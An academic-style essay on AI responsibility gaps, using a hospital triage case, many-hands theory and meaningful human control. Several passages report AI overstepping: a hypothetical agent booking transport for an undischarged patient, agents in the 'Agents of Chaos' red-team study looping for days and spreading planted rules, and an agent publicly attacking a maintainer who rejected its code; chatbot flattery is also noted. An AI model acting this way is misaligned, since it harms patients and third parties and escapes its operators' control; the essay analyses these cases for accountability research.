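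A better reply is that controlling a risk does not make someone blameworthy. Himmelreich deliberately sets the knowledge condition aside and says only that control *partly* grounds responsibility. Taking a risk can also be reasonable, as it is when a surgeon operates on a patient who would otherwise die. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a commander can be culpable for consciously deploying an unpredictable system that kills civilians, and so can a manager who puts a car on the road knowing nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in such decisions. The commander and the manager both know the system is unpredictable, so we can't infer from these examples whether people who had no way to know about a danger are culpable.

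### When nobody knew about the flaw

The hospital case as it stands has no responsibility gap, even by the standards of the argument's defenders. Matthias notes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a product without properly advertising its dangers. Sparrow clears manufacturers of responsibility for a known limitation only if they disclosed it, and this developer did not. The hospital also skipped a test it could have run.

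Now suppose the developer tested the system thoroughly and found no flaws. The hospital then tested it on 10,000 past patients, of whom only four had heart attacks with symptoms like nausea and an aching jaw. If the system underrates such patients 30% of the time, the chance that it ranked all four correctly is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so a careful hospital could easily have missed the flaw. If the system also calls patients by itself, so no nurse reviews the queue, the woman still dies even though nobody was careless.

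Whether this is a responsibility gap or just an accident depends on Himmelreich's third condition. If most competent nurses would also have missed her heart attack, a nurse who ranked her low would not have been to blame, and her death is an accident like the loss of the first Mars vehicle. If any competent nurse would have recognised it, a nurse who ranked her low would have been to blame, and this is a responsibility gap because nobody is to blame now.

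A hospital can reasonably use a system that makes mistakes no competent nurse would make, if the system endangers fewer patients overall. Suppose that nurses ranking patients by hand endangered twelve a year, and that the system endangers six, two of whom any competent nurse would have recognised as being in danger. If those two patients die, their families will have nobody to blame for errors that would have been inexcusable in a person.

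The argument therefore succeeds, but in far fewer cases than Matthias suggests. It applies only when the developer and operator were both careful and the system fails where a competent person would not. These conditions can hold even when the system is safer than the people it replaces.

### Whether a gap would matter

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts respondents into those who doubt there are any gaps, those who accept them but see little reason for concern, and those who find them worrying. Daniel Tigard, who belongs to the first group, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology has not opened a gap. He thus rejects an assumption shared by pessimists, who want to scale back or stop the use of AI, and optimists, who hope to bridge the gap. Peter Königs doubts that a gap would matter much if there were one.

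Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's detailed version of the second reply. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and we accept this as long as people took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept failures of AI systems on similar terms, provided the technology reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person small, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

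Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute. We can say what reasonable care means for a bridge, but not yet for a system whose behaviour emerges from training and depends on a chain of companies. They also worry that engineers would decide how much safety is enough, and report that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on professional opinion. These are good reasons to write public standards of care for AI, but they don't show that a harm would still be a moral problem if everyone had met a good standard.

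Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that gaps in blame matter partly because people who can escape blame have less reason to be careful. This is true of people who falsely claim a gap, but it is less of a worry with genuine gaps. Those arise only when everyone has been careful, so a hospital that wanted to rely on one would have to show that it had been careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also mention that victims may go without compensation, but the law can require compensation even when no one is at fault.

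The anger of victims is harder to deal with. As Himmelreich explains, Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but there is no culpable wrongdoer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* gives the corresponding objection to military robots, that there would be no "appropriate subject of punishment". A family's wish for punishment is understandable, but it isn't evidence that anyone deserves it. Danaher also points out the danger that people will look for a scapegoat. In a hospital that would probably be the nurse on duty, even if the system had called the patients without him.

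Danaher later argued that we should welcome some gaps when we face tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody. People can pretend that there was no real conflict, make one person own the decision, or delegate it, and each of these has drawbacks. Delegating to a machine can be less harmful, because no human has to carry the moral and psychological burden. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, for example, a doctor who chooses between them may think about it for years, and a system that applied a published rule would spare her that. This is a reasonable case for a few gaps, but it does not cover the woman in the waiting room, because there was a right answer about how urgently she needed a doctor and the system got it wrong.

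### Four kinds of gap

Most of this debate is about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI also threatens three other kinds of responsibility, and that a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | The developer and the hospital were both careful, and neither could have known about the flaw |
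| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to one another | A doctor can't tell the family why the woman had to wait |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A public hospital refers all questions to the developer, which says that the software is a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | Engineers improve the system's average accuracy and never ask which patients it underrates |

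These gaps have different causes. A doctor may be unable to explain a ranking because the model is opaque, but public accountability can fail even when the technology is simple. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors that could not or would not explain errors in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Active responsibility can fail because an engineer believes that harm to patients is not her concern, or because she knows that it is but lacks the training or confidence to resist her managers.

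Making the software explainable would therefore help less than one might expect. Experts might reconstruct a ranking months later, but this wouldn't show that anyone could have predicted it on the night. Blame also doesn't always require an explanation. A manager who knows that a system is unreliable with unusual symptoms, and uses it without safeguards, can be to blame even if nobody understands why it fails.

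The distinction is useful when nobody knew about the flaw. Nobody is culpable then, but the hospital can still tell the family what it tested, what it missed and what it will change. If it refused, the hospital would be at fault for adding a gap in moral accountability to the gap in blame.

### Taking responsibility in advance

Another proposal is that someone should volunteer to take responsibility before anything goes wrong. Matthias's account of ordinary machines already contains this idea, since an operator signals that she accepts responsibility for the result by following the manual. Before the triage system goes live, the hospital's medical director could similarly promise to answer for its errors, including those nobody could have foreseen.

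A promise like this can create duties. The director would have to investigate the death, explain it to the family and perhaps apologise, which is roughly what Himmelreich means by being answerable. If she had promised compensation, she would have to arrange that too. But a promise can't make her blameworthy for a flaw she had no way to discover. Similarly, a host who offers to pay for anything her guests break owes the price of a broken glass, but her offer doesn't make the breakage her fault.

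Sparrow objected to blaming the commander because it would be unfair to punish her for something she could not control. A volunteer has less cause to complain, provided she could have refused and can withdraw the system. If the hospital instead made a junior manager sign the promise or lose his job, it would only be choosing a scapegoat in advance.

Taking responsibility in advance can therefore close the gap in moral accountability but not the one in culpability. It may not satisfy a family that wants someone punished, though many families would probably rather have a named person who must give them answers than an institution that gives none.

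### Language-model agents

Recent papers apply the argument to agents built on language models. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers agents that hire people through online platforms to do physical tasks. The platform RentAHuman already allows this. In February 2026 it listed a request for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30.

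A more harmful version could happen at the hospital. The bed manager tells the agent to free some beds, and it books a private driver to take home a patient whom no doctor has discharged. The driver assumes that everything is in order. The manager never asked for this, the developer didn't predict it, and under the law software cannot have criminal intent. Krook argues that when an agent goes beyond its instructions in this way and commits a crime, there may be nobody responsible for it.

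That is more plausible for criminal guilt than for blame. Many crimes require intent or some other guilty state of mind, so perhaps nobody in this story committed one. But somebody at the hospital gave the agent a way to pay drivers and let it make bookings without approval, and we can blame that person if the danger was reasonably foreseeable.

Krook's own remedy suggests that users will often be able to foresee the risk. He proposes strict liability for users when a risk is common knowledge, and offences based on intent for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. If a risk is common knowledge, users can foresee it, so the second premise of Matthias's argument is false for that risk. Gaps should therefore shrink as failures become familiar. For example, after agents at many hospitals have hired drivers, another hospital can no longer use the excuse that it could not have foreseen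 this.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) finds a multi-layered responsibility gap in chatbots that people consult for advice. These chatbots sometimes invent facts and tend to tell users what they want to hear. Both behaviors emerge from training, without the model deciding to deceive, and no engineer, designer or service provider controls a particular answer. In what the paper calls "mutual deflection", each of these parties can therefore point to the system's complexity to play down their own share of responsibility.

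But the paper also says that we can describe a model's tendencies in aggregate even when we can't explain why it produced a particular word. Responsibility depends on knowing those tendencies. A company that knows its chatbot flatters people in distress and leaves it that way can be responsible for the resulting harm even if it didn't foresee the sentence that caused it. People may avoid blame by shifting it to one another, but that doesn't show they are blameless.

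People can also intervene before these agents act, because the language model only proposes actions and the software around it carries them out. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns causal responsibility to whatever receives a proposal and acts on it, however inappropriate the proposal was. In the hospital's case this is the software, which its makers could have programmed to reject any transport booking for a patient without a doctor's discharge. If they left out that check when they could have foreseen the problem, the model's unpredictability does little to excuse them.

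Sometimes people are at fault for a harm but nobody can identify them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes agents built on open-source code from contributors around the world, where tracing a harm to one person may be practically impossible. This is a problem of evidence, and better records could reduce it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use "responsibility gap" in another sense, to mean a bad outcome that no single participant had a guaranteed way to prevent. This kind of gap can occur in a group of people with no machine involved.

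## Dividing responsibility among developers, operators and users

The responsibility gap that Matthias described depends on a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict. A gap can also arise when many people each contribute a little to a harm, even if everything they use is predictable. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and co-authors, defines it as a situation where we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but can't reasonably hold any individual responsible for it.

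Responsibility can be hard to assign because many people were involved or because nobody could predict what the system would do, and either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a hospital ranks patients with a printed chart that gives nausea a low score. Anyone who read the chart could predict how it would rank a woman whose heart attack shows up as nausea, but the publisher, the hospital and the nurse might each assume that somebody else had tested it. If a doctor instead builds an AI triage system and runs it alone in her own clinic, nobody else is involved, but she may still be unable to foresee how it will rank a particular patient.

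Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, note that writers use "responsibility gap" for both the problem of unpredictable machines and the problem of many hands. Testing helps with the first, and a clearer division of tasks helps with the second. Some systems need both remedies. Krook points out that a language-model agent's actions can depend on its standing instructions, the user's request, the text it generates, and what it receives from its tools and other agents. If the bed-finding agent presses a ward too hard, several people may have contributed to that behavior.

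### What each party knows

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, other companies may adapt it for a particular purpose, and an organisation such as a bank uses it. At the end of the chain is a recipient, who experiences the result but had no part in producing it.

The developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how each customer will use it. The hospital knows its patients and staffing but may not know the model's weaknesses. The nurse knows the patient but often doesn't know how the model fails or what the hospital has tested. Companies between the developer and the user adapt the model to the setting where it can do harm, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

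Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation using the system may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons, as the triage developer perhaps did. A supplier may not know it has created one. Or the risk may arise only when two products are used together. For example, the hospital's records software might file an aching jaw under dental problems, which does no harm until the triage system reads the file and lowers the patient's priority.

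*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents often use tools made by other companies, and that these companies count as neither model providers nor system providers under the EU's AI Act. The company that makes a bed-booking tool could therefore affect what the bed-finding agent does without having a provider's duties.

Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody in the chain has a complete picture, so it would be wrong to put all the responsibility on one party. That is true, but the parties could easily get some of the information they lack. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy a triage system until the developer disclosed the system's known failures, and the developer could ask which patients the hospital treats.

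### Five rules that conflict

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated organisation primarily responsible. Other possible rules assign responsibility to whoever profits or whoever has the relevant role. The table applies five rules to the hospital case and to a version in which the developer did send a warning but a hospital manager ignored it.

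| Who should answer | As the case stands | If a manager ignored a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever had control | The nurse for this ranking, the hospital for using the system | The same |
| Whoever knew of the danger | The developer | The developer and the hospital |
| Whoever profits | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer |
| Whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply | The developer, by sending a warning | The hospital, by acting on it |
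| Whoever holds the role | The nurse, as supervisor | The nurse, as supervisor |

The profit and role rules lead to the same result in both versions, although the developer behaved much better in the second. This makes them poor rules for blame, which should depend on what people did. A volunteer who hid the flaw and gave the triage system away would be just as blameworthy as a company that hid the flaw and sold it. Profit is a better reason for making someone pay compensation than for blaming them, since a company that earns money from a risky product can usually set some aside for the people it harms.

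A person may have a role without the power to carry it out. If the hospital appointed an "AI safety lead" who was not allowed to switch the system off, the role rule would assign blame to someone who could do very little.

The rule that responsibility falls on whoever could most easily have prevented the harm gives different results depending on whether we count the effort for one patient or for a whole year. Suppose the department sees 60,000 patients a year and a proper second look takes two minutes. Checking everyone would take 2,000 hours of nursing a year, whereas the developer could warn all its customers in an afternoon. For this one patient, though, two minutes of the nurse's time would have been the easiest way to prevent the harm. The yearly figure is fairer, because nobody knew in advance which patient would need the second look. It is a good guide to who should have a duty in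 future, but it can point to someone who didn't know there was anything to prevent.

The best guide to blame is what each party knew or should have found out, together with what it could control. On this basis, the developer is most to blame, then the hospital. The nurse is least to blame unless any competent nurse would have recognised the heart attack.

Blaming one party doesn't reduce the blame on another. The developer's silence is just as wrong if the hospital was careless too, which is one reason numerical shares of responsibility need not add up to one. Compensation is different. The family can recover its loss only once, so any amount the hospital pays reduces what the developer has to pay.

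### When nobody could have saved the patient alone

Suppose the hospital's rules move a patient to the front of the queue only if two of three safeguards indicate danger: a notice from the developer about unusual symptoms, an alert based on the hospital's own test, and the nurse's assessment. The developer sent no notice, the hospital ran no test, and the nurse made no assessment of his own.

The patient needed two safeguards to survive. If only the nurse had raised the alarm, the patient would have had one safeguard and still died. She would also have died if only the developer or only the hospital had acted. Any two of them could have saved her. This is a responsibility void, an outcome that a group could have avoided but no single member could have, given what the others did.

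All three omissions are still causes under the NESS test, because any two of them were enough to ensure her death but one alone was not.

Each party could truthfully say that acting would have made no difference, but only because the other two also failed. That also doesn't explain why the developer kept quiet when it expected hospitals to run their own tests. We can still blame each party for not doing its part, but it is harder to blame any one of them for the death. We might blame them as a group, but that is convincing only to the extent that they could have coordinated. The developer and the hospital could have agreed in their contract who would do what, while the nurse probably had no say in it.

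### What the formal studies prove

Jiang and Naumov study procedures in which parties act one at a time in a fixed order, each knowing what the earlier ones did. They formally define a party as responsible for a harm if, on its turn, it could have prevented the harm no matter what later parties did.

The order in which people decide can greatly change who is responsible. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, a woman and two men enter a dance competition, and their team must present a woman and a man in the same colour. If all three choose costumes at once, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible for a mismatch. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible. If she chooses first, either man could match her, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this result diffusion and regard it as a defect, because each man can leave the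 problem to the other and blame him afterwards.

Even when people decide in sequence, sometimes none of them is responsible for the outcome, in the sense of having been able to prevent it alone. In many US states, for example, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses first, the governor can't overrule it, but the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, so neither is responsible for the execution in this sense.

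The hospital's two-of-three rule has a similar weakness. Suppose the developer acts first, then the hospital, then the nurse, and each knows the earlier actions. The patient can die in four ways.

| Who used their safeguard | Who could have guaranteed her survival |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody |
| Only the nurse | Nobody |
| Only the hospital | The nurse |
| Only the developer | The hospital and the nurse |

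The first two rows are voids and the last is a case of diffusion. In the third row, only the nurse counts as responsible, even though the developer knowingly hid the flaw. The test measures only who had the power to prevent the death, not what they knew or owed the patient, so it can't be a complete account of moral responsibility.

Jiang and Naumov's main result is that checking a large procedure for voids and diffusion is computationally hard. Ruling out voids requires showing that, for every harmful sequence of choices, some party had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever choices followed. Thirty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a billion combinations, and no known method avoids this growth in general. Ruling out diffusion is somewhat easier in theory, and ruling out both is no harder than ruling out diffusion alone. Jiang and Naumov also show that having the parties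 act in sequence can't remove diffusion that exists when they act simultaneously.

Letting a single party decide everything avoids both problems. Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see what the others have done, the procedures they study must come close to this to be free of voids. Each must be an "elected dictatorship", in which at some point one party can settle the outcome either way. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a related result by Braham and van Hees about groups that judge options by several criteria.

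A less drastic remedy is to combine some of the parties' powers. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, show that this can remove a void. If the hospital had trained the triage system itself, it would have controlled two of the three safeguards and could have saved the patient whatever the nurse did. They also prove that if control can be divided so that at least two parties are responsible for every harm, it can be divided that way between just two parties, and the same holds for any larger number. Their method for finding such a division is fast because it starts from a complete map of the procedure instead of a compact formula.

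They recommend this arrangement and call it peer oversight, but it is much the same as what Jiang and Naumov call diffusion and want to avoid. Both views have merit, because a patient is better off when two people can save her, but only if neither assumes that the other will.

### Whom experts would hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries who should address 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts rated seven kinds of party from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

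Experts gave developers of general-purpose models median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies the same ratings on most risks. Median ratings were mostly 3 or lower for users and 2 or 3 for people affected by AI decisions, although the experts considered these two groups the most vulnerable. Organisations that deploy AI had moderate to high ratings on many risks.

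Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus only if most experts chose the median and at least 90% were within a point of it. Experts agreed most about who was primarily responsible and least about who was moderately responsible. One expert argued that users should answer for discrimination more than general-purpose developers do, comparing developers to a knife maker who would make only blunt knives if held responsible for knife crime. Another compared AI to social media, where individuals share false information but platforms are the best place to stop it. Experts also disagreed about the companies that supply computing power. One thought that holding them responsible would mean giving up privacy, while another pointed out that they often control which tools for detecting bias are available and at what price. Saeri and colleagues think such disputes are largely about values, so more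 data would not settle them.

The ratings concern who should reduce a risk, not who deserves blame after a death. They also combine whether a party can address the risk, whether it should, and how far it causes the harm, so a 5 for developers could reflect any of these. The company behind the triage system would probably count as a specialised developer, a separate category from the makers of general-purpose models, so their high ratings don't automatically apply to it. Only nine of the experts worked at a leading AI company, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

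Saeri and colleagues describe the same tension that appears in the formal studies. Sharing responsibility among several parties can provide "defense in depth", with each one catching what another missed, but it can also create an "accountability sink", where nobody ends up responsible because everyone shares the responsibility.

### Interviews with people who build and study AI

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines how such sinks arise. It analyses 15 papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals, and identifies 20 conditions that undermine accountability, in nine categories.

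The problem of many hands can be divided into four forms. Responsibility can spread among teams inside one organisation or among companies in a supply chain. It can keep spreading as agents create further agents, so the list of contributors is never complete. A company with enough market power can also set the terms on which everyone else works while avoiding accountability itself. A machine-learning engineer compared AI developers who blame a component to Boeing blaming a supplier.

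The interviews also showed that many people who build AI systems have never come across the ethical guidelines and professional standards that apply to them, a problem the 15 papers had missed. Writing more standards would do little for these people. The analysis found only six passages about people who have formal responsibility without authority, three in the papers and three in the interviews. These counts measure how much material supports each condition, not how common it is.

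Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". They mean effort that leaves the arrangement unchanged, and in that narrow sense the claim is true. They accept that allocating tasks clearly can deal with confusion inside an organisation, and that new rules or incentives could change most of the other conditions. They consider a case beyond repair when the only candidate to hold accountable is an AI system that can't experience punishment or remorse. The hospital's case is not of this kind, because it could name a person to answer for the triage system tomorrow.

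### Agents that set one another off

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of language-model agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, and had email, a chat server and extensive control of their own computers.

A researcher who did not own the agents told two of them, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and designed a coordination protocol. Flux also set up a background task to check for new messages indefinitely. In another test, a researcher planted an editable list of rules in an agent's memory, and the agent sent a link to it to a second agent without being asked.

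Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's. They leave open whether responsibility belongs to the agent's owner, the person who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed it. Responsibility is easier to trace in their own examples than this suggests, because one person started the nine-day conversation on purpose and another had set up the agents to take orders from people who didn't own them.

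Responsibility can be harder to assign when nobody is making trouble. Suppose the emergency department and the surgical department each have a bed-finding agent. The first requests beds, and the second releases some held for tomorrow's operations. The first agent treats this as a sign that beds are plentiful and requests more, until the hospital has to cancel twelve operations. Each department can say that its agent worked as intended. The person to question is whoever connected the two agents without limiting what one could get from the other. If nobody made that decision, the people to question are the managers who let it happen by default.

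Agents can also restrain one another. A researcher asked two agents separately to move a file. One complied, while the other refused and later warned the first that the request looked like manipulation. In a different test, two agents correctly rejected an email from someone claiming to be their real owner. But both had checked by asking the chat account that the email described as stolen, so their agreement added no evidence. Shared flaws like this weaken peer oversight as a safeguard. Mohsen and Naumov's theorem counts the parties that could have prevented a harm, and it would count two copies of one model as two even if they always made the same mistake.

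### Software from an agent with no known owner

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name crabby-rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. A volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it because the project doesn't accept contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Nguyen and colleagues report that the person operating the agent remained unidentified for more than a week, and that OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability.

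The same agent had also submitted code to SymPy, a mathematics library, whose policy assumed that a human was behind every contribution. A message on the project's mailing list described the problem: "In the agent case no human will be held accountable for what it's doing".

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the policies of six open-source organisations. Only matplotlib and LLVM, which makes tools for building software, explicitly addressed agents acting on their own. The other four made "the contributor" responsible but did not cover cases where no person filled that role. Manita proposed an amendment to SymPy's policy the day after the community discovered the gap, but the project closed the proposal without adopting it, and the issue was still open in May.

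The operator installed the agent, let it publish without approval and could have stopped it, so this is neither a responsibility void nor a gap of the kind Matthias described. The operator's anonymity made it hard to hold anyone to account, but it didn't reduce the operator's responsibility. The licence doesn't reduce it either, since a disclaimer can at most affect who has to pay.

LLVM's policy shows how a project can avoid the problem for the code it accepts. Under the policy, a human contributor counts as the author of any AI-generated code and is expected to answer reviewers' questions about it. If nobody can, the project can reject the code. The hospital could likewise refuse bookings from any outside agent unless a named person takes responsibility for the agent. However, such rules control only what an organization accepts. Matplotlib's ban kept the agent's code out of the library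 but could not stop the agent from attacking Shambaugh on its own website.

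## Control, and what a human supervisor can answer for

Making a named person answer for a system, as LLVM's policy does for code, is fair only if that person has some control over what the system does. Organisations often try to provide this control by putting a human "in the loop", who must approve the system's actions or can step in to stop them. The woman died in the waiting room even though the triage nurse was in the loop and could move any patient up.

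In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments wanted something stronger, which they called meaningful human control. The phrase became popular before anyone had explained in detail what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

Both conditions come from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people control their own actions. In their view, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. A man whose severe agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help a stranger he sees in trouble doesn't meet the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing doesn't meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part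 of the process through which people act, and adapt the requirements to fit.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. We test for this by asking whether the system would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did so without error, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

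Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may legitimately blame that person for its effects. The person need not be present when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but we trace her responsibility back to her decision to drink.

A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, and that control is why the commander is culpable.

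### Applying the conditions to the nurse

The triage system is much like the wolf program. The sickest patients should go first, so the system should respond to urgency. Instead, it responds to typical symptoms, which usually accompany urgency. If the same heart attack had caused crushing chest pain, the woman would have been near the top of the queue.

The software therefore fails the tracking condition for patients like her. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to the whole arrangement, including the people in it. If the nurse reliably caught the heart attacks that the software missed, he and the software together would track urgency. The hospital could have checked whether its nurses did this by comparing the rankings they had accepted with the patients' later diagnoses.

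Tracing is more complicated. The nurse knows that he will answer for the queue but does not know that the software underrates unusual symptoms. The developer knows about the flaw but may consider the queue the hospital's business. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers, who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders, who feel responsible but overrate the weapon. They conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, because nobody has both kinds of understanding.

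That conclusion doesn't follow from their own definition, which requires only that someone be *in a position* to understand that others may blame them. The triage developer's managers clearly were. If they also had to feel responsible, a company could create a gap by hiring people who didn't care. Feeling responsible matters for prevention, the other purpose of tracing, but indifference before the death does not excuse the developer afterwards.

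Users have some duty to check a system before relying on it. Van den Hoven argues that before a flight, a pilot should check, or have someone check for him, whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent in the air. But a pilot has to trust engineers and inspectors, and if they let him down, they may be responsible. The nurse could have asked to see the hospital's test results and would have learned that there were none. Not asking was a small failing for someone working a night shift, but a much larger one for the managers who gave him the software.

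### Turning the conditions into tests

Later work has tried to make the conditions more practical. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which increases as a system's behaviour varies more closely with its controllers' reasons. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, applies both conditions to clinical decision-support software and takes tracking to mean that the software can adjust to moral or factual input.

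A hospital could measure tracking by pairing past patients whose cases were equally urgent, one with typical symptoms and one with unusual ones. Suppose in 100 pairs the system ranks 97 of the typical patients as urgent but only 70 of the others. The difference of 27 shows how much the system responds to typical symptoms instead of urgency. To check tracing, the hospital could ask the person who is supposed to answer for the system what mistakes it makes, and compare the answer with the test results.

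Before running such tests, the hospital has to decide whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this open, requiring only that the reasons be human and relevant. They suggest that a self-driving car should follow public traffic rules rather than a particular driver's interpretation of them. Hospital managers may want a short average wait, while nurses want the sickest patients seen first. A system that tracked the managers' reasons perfectly could still have left the woman waiting.

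Control can also come from changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that separate lanes could keep an automated car under control even if it can't handle cyclists safely. Similarly, the hospital could give every adult with unexplained nausea or jaw pain a quick heart recording on arrival, wherever the software ranks them.

### Why a person in the loop may lack control

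Some supervisors have too little time. Porter and colleagues require that a role be achievable, and they call it unrealistic to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the same point about systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

Other supervisors have enough time but not enough information. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that operators often have to decide without a complete picture, and that the way a system presents information can bias them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes such a case at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full.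 Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

People also stop checking systems that are usually right. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, discusses research on this "automation complacency". People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable system gets less careful supervision. If the triage system makes one dangerous error per 500 patients and the nurse sees 40 patients a shift, he will work about 12 shifts between errors. His skill at triage may also fade. Elish cites research showing that pilots' skills decline when automation takes over, and that pilots are bad at taking over in an emergency at the last minute.

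Finally, a supervisor may lack the authority to refuse, as when a safety lead is not allowed to switch the system off. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, call this a "double bind". Formal authority may not be enough either. If the hospital made nurses justify every override in writing but never asked why they accepted a ranking, few would override one on a busy night.

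Some systems flag cases for human review only when their confidence is low. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes a rule for dividing responsibility when these systems are used. If the system doesn't flag a case and gets it wrong, responsibility lies with the system and whoever designed the flagging. If it flags the case, and a person working alone would have made the same error, responsibility lies with the human reviewer.

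The first half of the rule sensibly holds designers responsible, since a reviewer can't correct a decision that never reaches him. The second half is unfair because it holds the reviewer responsible for errors that Qi and colleagues describe as beyond the abilities of both the human and the AI. The rule also handles over-reliance badly. Suppose the system flags a case and the nurse, who would have judged it correctly alone, defers to the system's wrong suggestion. The error counts as avoidable, so the rule assigns it to the system and the designer of the flagging, even though the flagging worked.

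### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had developed the automated driving system and was also operating the test. The supervisor was Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

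| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, which brings Herzberg into an attentive driver's normal view | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
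| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Does not brake hard, because braking can no longer prevent the crash | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect that. Uber had programmed the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and give the safety driver time to take control.

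Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down towards it. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that, according to her lawyers, the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. In both accounts, she was looking away from the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

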